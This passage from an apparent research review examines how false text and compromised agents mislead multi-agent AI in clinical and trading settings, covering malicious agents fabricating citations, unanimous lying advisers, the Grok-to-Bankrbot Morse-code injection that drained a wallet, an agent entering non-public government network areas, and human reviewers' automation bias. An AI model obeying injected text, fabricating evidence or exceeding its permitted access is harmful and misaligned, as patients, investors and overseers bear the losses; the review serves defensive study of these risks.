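*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured such losses outside medicine, in debates between copies of the same small model. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, at least one agent found the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team's final answer was right in only 20.7%. In about three in five of the cases where an agent had found the right answer, the team still gave a wrong one.

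### When the corruption starts inside the team

If an attacker compromises one agent and leaves the patient's record alone, the other agents still have clean evidence. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious one that invented citations, fabricated evidence and claimed that other professionals agreed with it. They gave the teams harmful medical requests, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

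| Topology | Fall in safety score after one round |
|---|---|
| Decentralised, with no leader | 2.7% |
| Centralised, with a leader who decides | 3.6% |
| Layers, each passing its work to the next | 4.5% |
| Shared pool that every agent reads and writes to | 9.6% |

The falls in score are modest, and the largest came where the malicious agent could show its text to every other agent at once. Three rounds of discussion increased the centralised team's fall from 3.6% to 18.7%, while the decentralised team's stayed at 2–3%. Extra agents diluted the malicious agent's influence in the shared pool, where the score fell by 13.4% with three agents and 8.4% with six. A shared patient record has the same weakness as a shared pool, but extra agents would not protect against a false note in the record, because they would read it too.

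These results can't be compared with those of Sakib and colleagues because a fall in an average ethics score is not an attack success rate. A 9.6% fall could mean slightly worse replies throughout or a few dangerous ones.

One compromised agent does more damage when it holds facts that the others can't see. *MESA* (2026) corrupted one communication channel at a time in teams doing non-medical tasks. The attack succeeded about 7% of the time in debates, where every agent had the same question, and up to about 35% of the time in customer service, where each role held some of the facts needed for the decision.

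Designers of clinical systems therefore face a trade-off. If all the agents read a shared record, they can contradict a compromised agent, but a false note in the record reaches all of them. If only one agent reads the drug history, the others see a false entry only through its report, but they can't check that report. Having a second agent read the same history from another source, such as the pharmacy's own records, would avoid both problems, provided the false entry hadn't been copied there.

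Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, tested the extreme case, where every adviser lies. An agent acting as a doctor received a question about a common drug treatment and advice from four assistants, who all recommended the same wrong treatment. In one example, the guideline treatment for high blood pressure was lisinopril. The assistants claimed that newer protocols advised against it, and the doctor agent prescribed hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

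Across 50 questions, mostly run on Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded every time when the researchers programmed the doctor agent to accept any view shared by more than three assistants. It succeeded 98% of the time when they told the agent to respect the majority, and just as often when they told it to reason independently.

The experiment proves less than these rates suggest. The 100% follows from how the researchers programmed the agent. They also counted any difference from the reference answer as a successful attack, including a different dose or frequency, and the independent doctor agent often named the right drug with the wrong dose. They report no run without the lying assistants, so nobody can tell how many of those dosing errors the assistants caused. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the reference answers. A verifier blocked every attack, but that was almost guaranteed because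 it checked prescriptions against the same reference answers. The hydroxyzine case does show that unanimous bad advice can override a guideline the agent knows, since the agent mentioned lisinopril before rejecting it.

A single wrong suggestion did much less harm in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). A doctor agent running on GPT-4.1 questioned a simulated patient for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. The researchers inserted a comment, as a human colleague might, at the turn where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had shifted most sharply. The comment suggested a medical specialty and a type of illness.

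Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 50% to 48% over 50 cases, a difference of one case. Correct suggestions raised it to 56%, or to 60% when they included reasons. In one dialogue, the comment proposed viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The doctor agent considered it, but pointed to the patient's rigidity, sweating and long use of haloperidol, which fit a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs. These findings kept the right diagnosis under consideration, whereas the newborn's findings did not.

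The result was worse in 25 cases where the diagnosis had shifted sharply during both the patient interview and the specialist consultation. Wrong suggestions during the interview cut accuracy from 60% to 32%, or from 15 correct diagnoses to 8. During the consultation, they cut it to 40–48%. An early mistake may do more damage because it affects which questions the doctor agent asks next. The study also tested repeated suggestions, but those results are hard to use because it reports a baseline of 19% for the same 25 cases, which is impossible with 25 cases.

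Wrong suggestions also led the doctor agent to order more tests and disagree more often with the specialist, while correct ones sometimes led it to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist. The agent would skip the same check if a persuasive early suggestion were wrong, and a hospital that treated a quick, smooth consultation as a sign of quality could miss this.

### The right answer lost without an attacker

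Teams can also spread unintentional mistakes. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six clinical team designs on 14,400 cases with no attacker, using both text and medical images. An auditing model checked each discussion for ten kinds of failure.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated its initial view without going back to the evidence | 98.42% |
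| An agent answered without the specialist reasoning its role called for | 42.73% |
| The final step trusted an agent because of its role | 28.76% |
| An agent stated a finding that the case didn't support | 16.63% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.11% |

In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label in the image for a surgical clamp. The other agents based their reasoning on the nonexistent clamp, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. A false note planted by an attacker could spread in the same way. In another case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain. Two other agents called the spaces normal, and the final answer matched theirs.

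The 5.11% understates how often a correct minority loses, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the agents never disagreed. The rate was 17–19% at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds. Longer discussions may not be the cause, since teams that agree early may never reach those rounds and the remaining cases are probably harder. An agent that repeats a correct view does no direct harm, but the 98.42% does mean that the fourth agent to agree has usually added no new check.

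Medical experts checked a sample of the auditing model's judgments. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures among 200 examples it had passed, so the rates are approximate. Zhu and colleagues also found that many teams scored lower than a single model when that model was strong, which fits the clean results for MDAgents.

Developers sometimes take agreement as evidence that a system is reliable. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a clinical decision-support system whose developers judged it reliable because its answers varied little over five runs. A false allergy in the patient's record could produce the same wrong answer in all five runs. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians treat a unanimous answer as a hypothesis and look at the votes, the dissenting reasons and the evidence behind them.

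### What exam questions leave out

Most of these experiments use exam questions, which make success easy to measure because each has fixed options and one accepted answer. A real patient's record is longer, comes from many authors and changes as test results arrive. Contrary evidence in the record could weaken the effect of a false note, but the effect could also grow if clinicians copy the note forward until it appears to have several independent sources.

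Agents answering an exam question also have to choose an answer. A clinical team that doubted the note about the newborn could repeat a test, telephone the specialist who supposedly wrote it or give the drug while waiting for an answer. The benchmarks also mostly leave out the patient's wishes and the hospital's procedures, which matter too. An agent that can order tests or look up the author of a note might do better than the teams in these studies, or it might find more false text.

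A wrong exam answer is also a poor measure of harm. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiologists rated how serious each wrong option would be for a patient, and they agreed barely more often than chance. Sakib and colleagues chose their wrong answers at random, so some of their successful attacks may have led to harmless treatments. An attacker who picked a plausible and dangerous alternative might succeed more or less often than their averages suggest.

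The findings are also limited because Sakib and colleagues tested only open models, and the Llama model that did worst dates from 2024. The licensing questions have been public since 2020, so some may have been in the models' training data. If so, a false note may be less likely to change a model's answer to those questions than its answer about a new patient.

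## Has this happened, and how far could one false item spread?

False reports moved share prices long before language models could trade on them. In most of the experiments above, researchers put the false text straight into the model's input, but in two well-known hoaxes somebody first had to get the false text published.

### Two hoaxes without language models

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release service Internet Wire, emailed the service a fake release in the name of Emulex, a Californian technology company. In it he claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that the company was lowering its reported earnings and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating. According to the SEC (2001), several news organisations republished the release the next day. Over 16 minutes the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's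 market value by $2.2 billion. The Nasdaq exchange then halted trading, and after the hoax came to light the price recovered to close at $105.75.

The recovery did not help anyone who had already sold. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at just over $240,000, or about $1 for every $450 that investors lost. A hoax can therefore do far more damage than the attacker's profit suggests.

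On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had lost $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Prices soon recovered, and Newsday reported that all the major indexes ended the day higher. Some traders blamed automatic trading for the sharp fall and rebound.

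DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on the AP's own news wire. A program that compared the tweet with the wire would have had a reason to wait. The same check would have been less useful against the Emulex release, which came through a service that companies do use.

For their review of trading designs, Wang and Saxena replayed both hoaxes to three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash), each managing an account with 300 shares. When given the Emulex release with the company's name changed, all three sold everything every time. When given the AP post, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation.

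Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", but in only 28% when they put the name back. Most of the replies in which it didn't sell named the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. Gemini seems to have recognized a famous case without being any more likely to flag similar claims. A firm that tests its agent on well-known hoaxes could therefore trust it too much.

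### Money lost by deployed agents

Attackers have also taken money from AI agents in live use. Two of the reported thefts involved cryptocurrency wallets, where nobody can cancel a completed transfer, so the owner depends on the recipient to return the money.

In May 2026 an X user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a message written in Morse code. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot, a separate agent that can move cryptocurrency, to send 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. Grok posted the translation publicly, and Bankrbot carried out the instruction. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000–$200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had first sent the wallet a digital gift that unlocked its transfer tools. Bankr, which runs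 Bankrbot, says that it has recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest is in dispute.

The attacker did not need the wallet's private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* traces the failure to the handoff between the two agents, where Bankrbot treated a translation as an authorized order. A trading team that accepts an intermediate output without checking its source has the same weakness. The account of the exploit relies largely on public posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* still describes the events only as reported.

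The other theft shows how easily an incident can be misclassified. Na and colleagues cite AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, as an agent that adversarial input steered into paying an attacker. In March 2025 the bot sent the attacker about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. But its maintainer blamed a break-in to the bot's dashboard and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Both accounts may be partly right. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records an allegation that the intruder used the dashboard to queue two fraudulent prompts, which told the agent to make the transfer. If so, the agent was compromised, and better judgement about public posts would not have prevented the loss.

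Na and colleagues also describe a loss they attribute to an unguarded action. According to the 2026 Cointelegraph headline they cite, an OpenAI employee's agent "accidentally" sent $442,000 to a beggar. The word "beggar" suggests that the recipient had asked for money, so outside text may have contributed even if nobody meant to deceive the agent. A hard limit on transfer size could have capped the loss whatever its cause.

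A software malfunction can cost far more than these thefts, even with no attacker or language model involved. In August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital reactivated code on one server, years after it had stopped using that code. Within 45 minutes, the firm's software had sent out over 4 million orders in response to just 212 from customers, and the firm lost more than $460 million, as Wang and Saxena recount.

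None of these losses came from a false news story that led a brokerage customer's agent to place a bad order. A loss like that could easily escape notice, because the customer would see only an ordinary trade that lost money.

### What has happened in hospitals

The two healthcare incidents that Bettelheim reports are about privacy. In 2024 an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital. In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network with information on the country's universal health programme, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Bettelheim doesn't mention injected text or any change to a patient's treatment in either case.

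The attacks on clinical models that Wang and Saxena list come from laboratory experiments, such as the hidden instructions in medical images and the poisoned training data described earlier. Neither source documents a patient harmed by text injected into a clinical system, but Wang and Saxena did not search hospitals' incident reports, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened.

Harm to a patient from corrupted text in their record would be hard to recognise. A patient who gets the wrong drug is already ill and may get worse for many reasons, whereas a cryptocurrency theft leaves a public record of the sum, the time and the receiving wallet. The clinician who approved the drug might report a prescribing error without mentioning the AI. To show that the text caused the error, the hospital would need to have kept what the model read, then run the same version of the model on the record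 without the suspect passage. It would have little reason to do this unless it already suspected the passage.

People do have a financial motive to plant such text. Wang and Saxena cite Finlayson and colleagues, who point out that medical reimbursement rules already reward manipulating the inputs to medical models. For example, a clinic might exaggerate a patient's symptoms so that an insurer's model approves a more expensive treatment. The insurer would lose money first, and the patient might be harmed only when the next clinician believed the exaggerated note.

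We would learn more from outside tests of live products than from a count of known incidents. The browser attack on GPT-5 and two other flagship models was close to such a test, but it used a simulated patient and included none of a hospital's own checks. The most useful product to test would be one that acts without a clinician's approval, such as a service that renews prescriptions, because nobody would check for errors caused by false text before they reached the patient.

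### One headline, many agents

One false item in a shared news feed can reach thousands of agents, whereas a mistake in one account mainly hurts its owner. If the agents run on similar models with similar instructions, they may all place the same order within minutes. Of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 run on models from the GPT-4 family.

Using several models helps less than it would if they were independent. Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The formula used earlier for clinical teams gives an average correlation of about 0.68 between pairs of these models. Wang and Saxena also cite Ross and colleagues, who found that language-model traders given the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and that more capable models behaved more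 alike.

To estimate how this could affect a price, Wang and Saxena first measured how their three models trade. Each model again held 300 shares, and in half the cases it received an unsourced headline claiming that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received it, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was for all 300 shares.

In the same researchers' fake-news study, where the agent owned no shares, a similar report changed only 29% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. The models also differed, but the comparison suggests that testing agents without shares can badly understate how agents that own shares would react.

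The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a true value of $100. Leaving out some detail, the price changes each second as follows:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \lambda_t\big[80\,(100-p_t) - s_t\big] + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the price, $s_t$ is the number of shares the agents and other sellers sell in that second, $\lambda_t$ is how far one share moves the price, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The first term in the bracket stands for value traders, who know what the share is worth and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price drops below $100.

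The price stops falling once the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells, after a drop of about $s/80$ dollars. If one investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, $s$ is 200 shares per second and the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. If 400 agents with 300 shares each sell the same 120,000 shares in four minutes, about as long as the TradingAgents design takes to make one decision, $s$ is 500 and the price should fall by $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, probably because the orders arrived in bursts and each share moved the price further as trading became more volatile.

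Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value. They ran each version of the market 50 times. With DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with each of the three models. At 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. An attacker who had sold the share short before posting the headline would have profited without tampering with any of the agents.

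US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too sharply, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. Trading never paused in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the gap between them stayed too small to trigger a pause.

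### A deeper crash with no attacker

Some of the models made a fall worse even without a false report. The table gives the average largest fall below $100 in each test.

| What started the fall | No agents | 400 Luna | 400 DeepSeek | 400 Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 220,000 shares sold over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

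The largest sale imitates the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the fall caused by this sale because they tend to sell when the price is dropping and their own position is losing money. When the first agents sell, the price drops further, which puts other agents into loss, and they sell too. Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, so they did not add to the fall.

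True news could set off the same kind of overreaction. When the share really lost 8% of its value, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value.

These results depend on a small sample of decisions. Wang and Saxena asked each model only nine times in each market situation, and the simulated agents copied the resulting percentages. When the researchers resampled the nine answers to account for this, the 17.3% figure ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%, but with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the smaller sale became a flash crash ranged from none to all.

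### How different are real traders?

The headline crash requires many agents to hold the same share, believe the same story and sell everything in one order within the same few minutes. Real investors own different shares, check their accounts at different times and often sell in stages. Some would see the fall as a chance to buy. Wang and Saxena varied several of these assumptions, using DeepSeek's decisions except where they mixed models.

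| Version of the market | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor, from day trader to retiree | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes, on its own schedule | 0% | 13% |

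Differences between agents matter mostly because they raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Timing makes the biggest difference. When agents kept their own schedules, 400 rarely caused a crash, but 600 caused one in 97% of runs. Selling in four stages prevented all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400. Mixing the models barely helped, because all three sell in response to this headline.

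Using a model that requires confirmation can limit the effect of a false item more than mixing several models that don't. After the AP post, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed the market in every run, while a market of Luna agents didn't react because they required confirmation first.

A stronger objection is that the simulated market is small. Selling $12 million of the simulated share over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to make a crash certain. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the share, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700 in total. The 1,500 agents would need $45 million in one company, or roughly 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. At present, the danger is more plausible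 for a small company that many agents own than for Apple or Microsoft.

The simulation could also understate the danger. Its value traders know that the share is still worth $100, so they buy without hesitation. In August 2000 nobody outside the company could be sure what Emulex was worth, and its price fell 59% even though no language models were involved. Buyers who can't tell whether a headline is true may wait, which would let the price fall further than it does in the simulation.

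### Text that agents pass on

The simulated agents affect one another only through the price. Agents that exchange messages can also pass on the false text itself, as Grok did to Bankrbot. Suppose that $k$ other agents read each corrupted agent's messages, and that each reader becomes corrupted with probability $p$ and starts sending the same text. Each corrupted agent then produces on average

$$R = kp$$

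new ones. If $R$ is below 1, the spread dies out. If it is above 1, the text can keep spreading. With ten readers per agent, the threshold is a success rate of only 10%, which many of the attacks described earlier exceed. Using published rates, Wang and Saxena calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if all of them ran on the frontier model that resisted injection best in a benchmark called LivePI.

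The calculation assumes that the text survives each retelling and that every agent can send messages as well as read them. A summary that leaves out the false claim would end the chain.

### A false entry in a patient's record

In health care, a false item could spread through the patient's record as it would through a shared feed, though much more slowly. Wang and Saxena compare the record to a market's order book, since every clinician, scribe and decision-support tool reads what earlier ones wrote. A compromised scribe can cause harm later, even if the patient in the room is unharmed, by adding a plausible entry that the next reader trusts.

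Suppose a patient mentions that her sister is allergic to penicillin, and an ambient scribe records the allergy as the patient's own. The clinician signs the draft without noticing the error. At the next visit, another clinician copies the note forward, and a nurse adds penicillin to the allergy list. When the patient later develops an infection that penicillin would treat best, the prescribing software blocks the drug. The software has correctly applied its hard limit to a false entry, much like the trading software that enforced a 10% cap using a corrupted ledger. An AI summary might then report that several notes document the allergy, although they all repeat the scribe's original error.

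How far the entry spreads depends on how often someone catches it. If each visit has a 20% chance of exposing the mistake, the entry has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of surviving five visits, and it lasts for five visits on average. If three tools read the record at each visit, the mistake enters an average of 15 analyses before anyone removes it. The 20% is invented, and Wang and Saxena give no measured rate for errors of this kind. The real chance of catching the mistake may also shrink over time, because each copy makes the entry look better supported.

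Most such errors affect only one patient. A false guideline in a library that a hospital's AI tools search would be closer to the fake headline, because it could affect every patient with the condition it covers. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment, not specific to medicine, in which planting five passages per question in a library of millions of texts made a search-based system give the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Some research designs give a clinical agent a notebook that it keeps between patients, so a false lesson from one case could influence the treatment of later ones.

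Traders can profit by correcting a false price, and in the simulation they brought the price back within minutes, but nobody earns a similar profit from finding a false allergy entry. Even after one hospital removes the entry from its record, the allergy remains in the discharge letter that another hospital has already scanned into its own.

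## Would a human approver notice?

In the penicillin example, a clinician signed the scribe's draft without noticing the mistake. Banks, brokers and hospitals rely on the same step whenever a person approves an action proposed by an agent. What the screen shows partly determines whether that person can tell a corrupted proposal from a sound one.

### What the reviewer sees

In the earlier example, the order is to buy $6,000 of a manufacturer's shares because of a contract that doesn't exist. A reviewer would typically see the order, a few lines of reasons and a note that the holding stays within its 10% cap. The reviewer can check the order size and the cap, but software already does that more reliably. The contract is the only false item, and the reviewer sees only a summary of it by the system that accepted the false report. If several agents repeated the report to one another, the summary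 may present the contract as something three analysts agree on.

For the newborn exposed to HIV, a reviewer who opened the record could find the viral load, which contradicted the false note. A reviewer who read only a summary would see it only if the system had included it. The error was also easy to overlook because the harmful advice was to do nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates *commission errors*, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which a clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt it. A reviewer can strike a wrong drug off a list of proposed treatments, but would have to think of a missing one unprompted.

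### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, held in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

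Physicians offered only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some wrong ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference arose in the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Some physicians may never have seen an error, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

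Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and has no baseline without advice. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the benefit of right advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below it. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so although the course didn't prevent the problem, we don't know whether it reduced it.

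In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each before seeing answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the right answer.

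Much depended on the citations.

| Starting position | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row is based on few decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supporting citations at random, so some questions may have been confusing enough to mislead both CORA and the physician. CORA also made its mistakes without anyone tampering with its sources. Still, someone who planted a false guideline would be supplying a citation that supports the wrong answer, and physicians did worst in that situation.

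People who have come to trust a system can be more vulnerable to its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not use a language model, but people reviewing a system that had worked well for months would be in a similar state of mind when an attack came.

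### The case for the human reviewer

Other experiments found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

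The 0.2% is low mainly because the model was seldom wrong. The 12 harmful cases are 10% of its 120 wrong predictions, which is still far better than the radiologists' result. This may be because a pathologist can directly judge the same tissue as the model, whereas someone approving an order based on a news report usually can't see whether the event happened.

People also reject advice that conflicts with what they know. *Do I Trust the AI?*, a 2026 study of how physicians see these models, gives the example of a model that suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure. Many doctors would object because extra fluid can overload a failing heart. The physicians in the study also distrusted conclusions without visible evidence. This scepticism protects well against an implausible recommendation with no evidence, but it may not catch a false kidney-function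 threshold that has an official-looking source and isn't obviously implausible.

Evidence from real clinics is also mildly encouraging. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to identify which notes were written by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot. They did little better than chance, which they take as evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But they didn't feed the chatbot false information, so we can infer little from the result about how those doctors would respond to a corrupted assessment.

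A human reviewer's greatest advantage may be the ability to check information by asking someone. A clinician can ask the patient whether she or her sister has the penicillin allergy, and a credit officer can call an employer about a payslip. Most of the agents in these experiments had no way to check information with its source. These checks take time, though, and a reviewer needs some reason to make them.

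Legal responsibility gives people a reason to check their agents' work. Robinhood's customers are responsible for every trade their agents place, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But approvers still can't check evidence that is missing from their screens, and a senior manager may never see the draft that causes the loss.

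### One corrupted draft in 5,000

Suppose a reviewer reviews 100 drafts a day, one draft in 5,000 is corrupted, and the reviewer catches half of the corrupted ones. In a year of 250 working days, the reviewer would see 25,000 drafts, of which five would be corrupted on average, and would catch two or three of those and approve the rest. About one reviewer in 12 would catch none all year ($e^{-2.5} \approx 8\%$).

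Someone who approved every draft unread would be right 99.98% of the time. A reviewer who reads carefully will still raise mostly false alarms. Querying just 1% of the sound drafts means one unnecessary query a day, or about 100 for every corrupted draft caught. Colleagues waiting for an order or a prescription will notice these queries long before they see any benefit.

A reviewer with other work to do is unlikely to stay vigilant when the drafts are nearly always fine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of how people allocate attention. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the number of corrupted drafts approved rises from 2.5 to 4 a year. The number caught falls from 2.5 to 1, so a manager who counts only the catches could conclude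 that the inputs have become cleaner.

None of the trials above reproduces these conditions. The Pakistani physicians faced errors in half their cases, 2,500 times the rate in this example, and had more than 12 minutes per case. A reviewer with 100 drafts and an eight-hour day has less than five minutes per draft. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so real reviewers, who see far fewer, could do worse than the trials suggest. They could also do better, because real consequences may make them more careful than people doing a written exercise, where mistakes harm no one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks rather than unfolding consultations.

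Real attacks also produce corrupted drafts in clusters. One false headline could corrupt 50 drafts in a morning, and a reviewer who saw 50 sell orders with the same reason might become suspicious. But brokerage customers who approve only their own agents' trades would each see just one of those orders.

### Traders, lenders and compliance staff

These experiments all tested health professionals, so their effect sizes can't be applied directly to traders, credit officers or compliance analysts. But there are reasons to expect financial reviewers to have similar trouble. People defer to a machine more as its advice becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A compliance analyst may find it very hard to check a summary of 30 foreign-language articles about a customer.

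Financial reviewers may also learn less from their mistakes. An order based on a false report can make money, as several did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and a loan based on a forged payslip may not default for a year. When it does, the borrower's real income is only one of many possible explanations.

Reviewers may also know little about the system they are checking. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

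### What helps people catch errors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the clearest test of a remedy, a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on accuracy ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

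The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The traffic light may also work less well against a corrupted record than against an error in ChatGPT's answer. If the three rating models read the same false note, they could all rate the wrong answer green.

Showing physicians the evidence behind a recommendation can make them easier to mislead, as CORA's citations did when they seemed to support a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The most useful evidence to show an approver is probably what the system didn't select, such as the original allergy test beside the copied note, or the company's own announcement beside the post about its contract.

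Reviewers who commit to a view before they see the advice can still be misled by it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing helped. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one.

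Committing first does leave a record of disagreement, which a hospital could use to choose cases for a second review. In 219 of the 736 decisions, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Reviewing those decisions would have covered all 48 cases in which a right answer was at risk, but it would have meant repeating 30% of the work. In another 44 decisions both were wrong, and the second review would have missed any in which they chose the same wrong answer.

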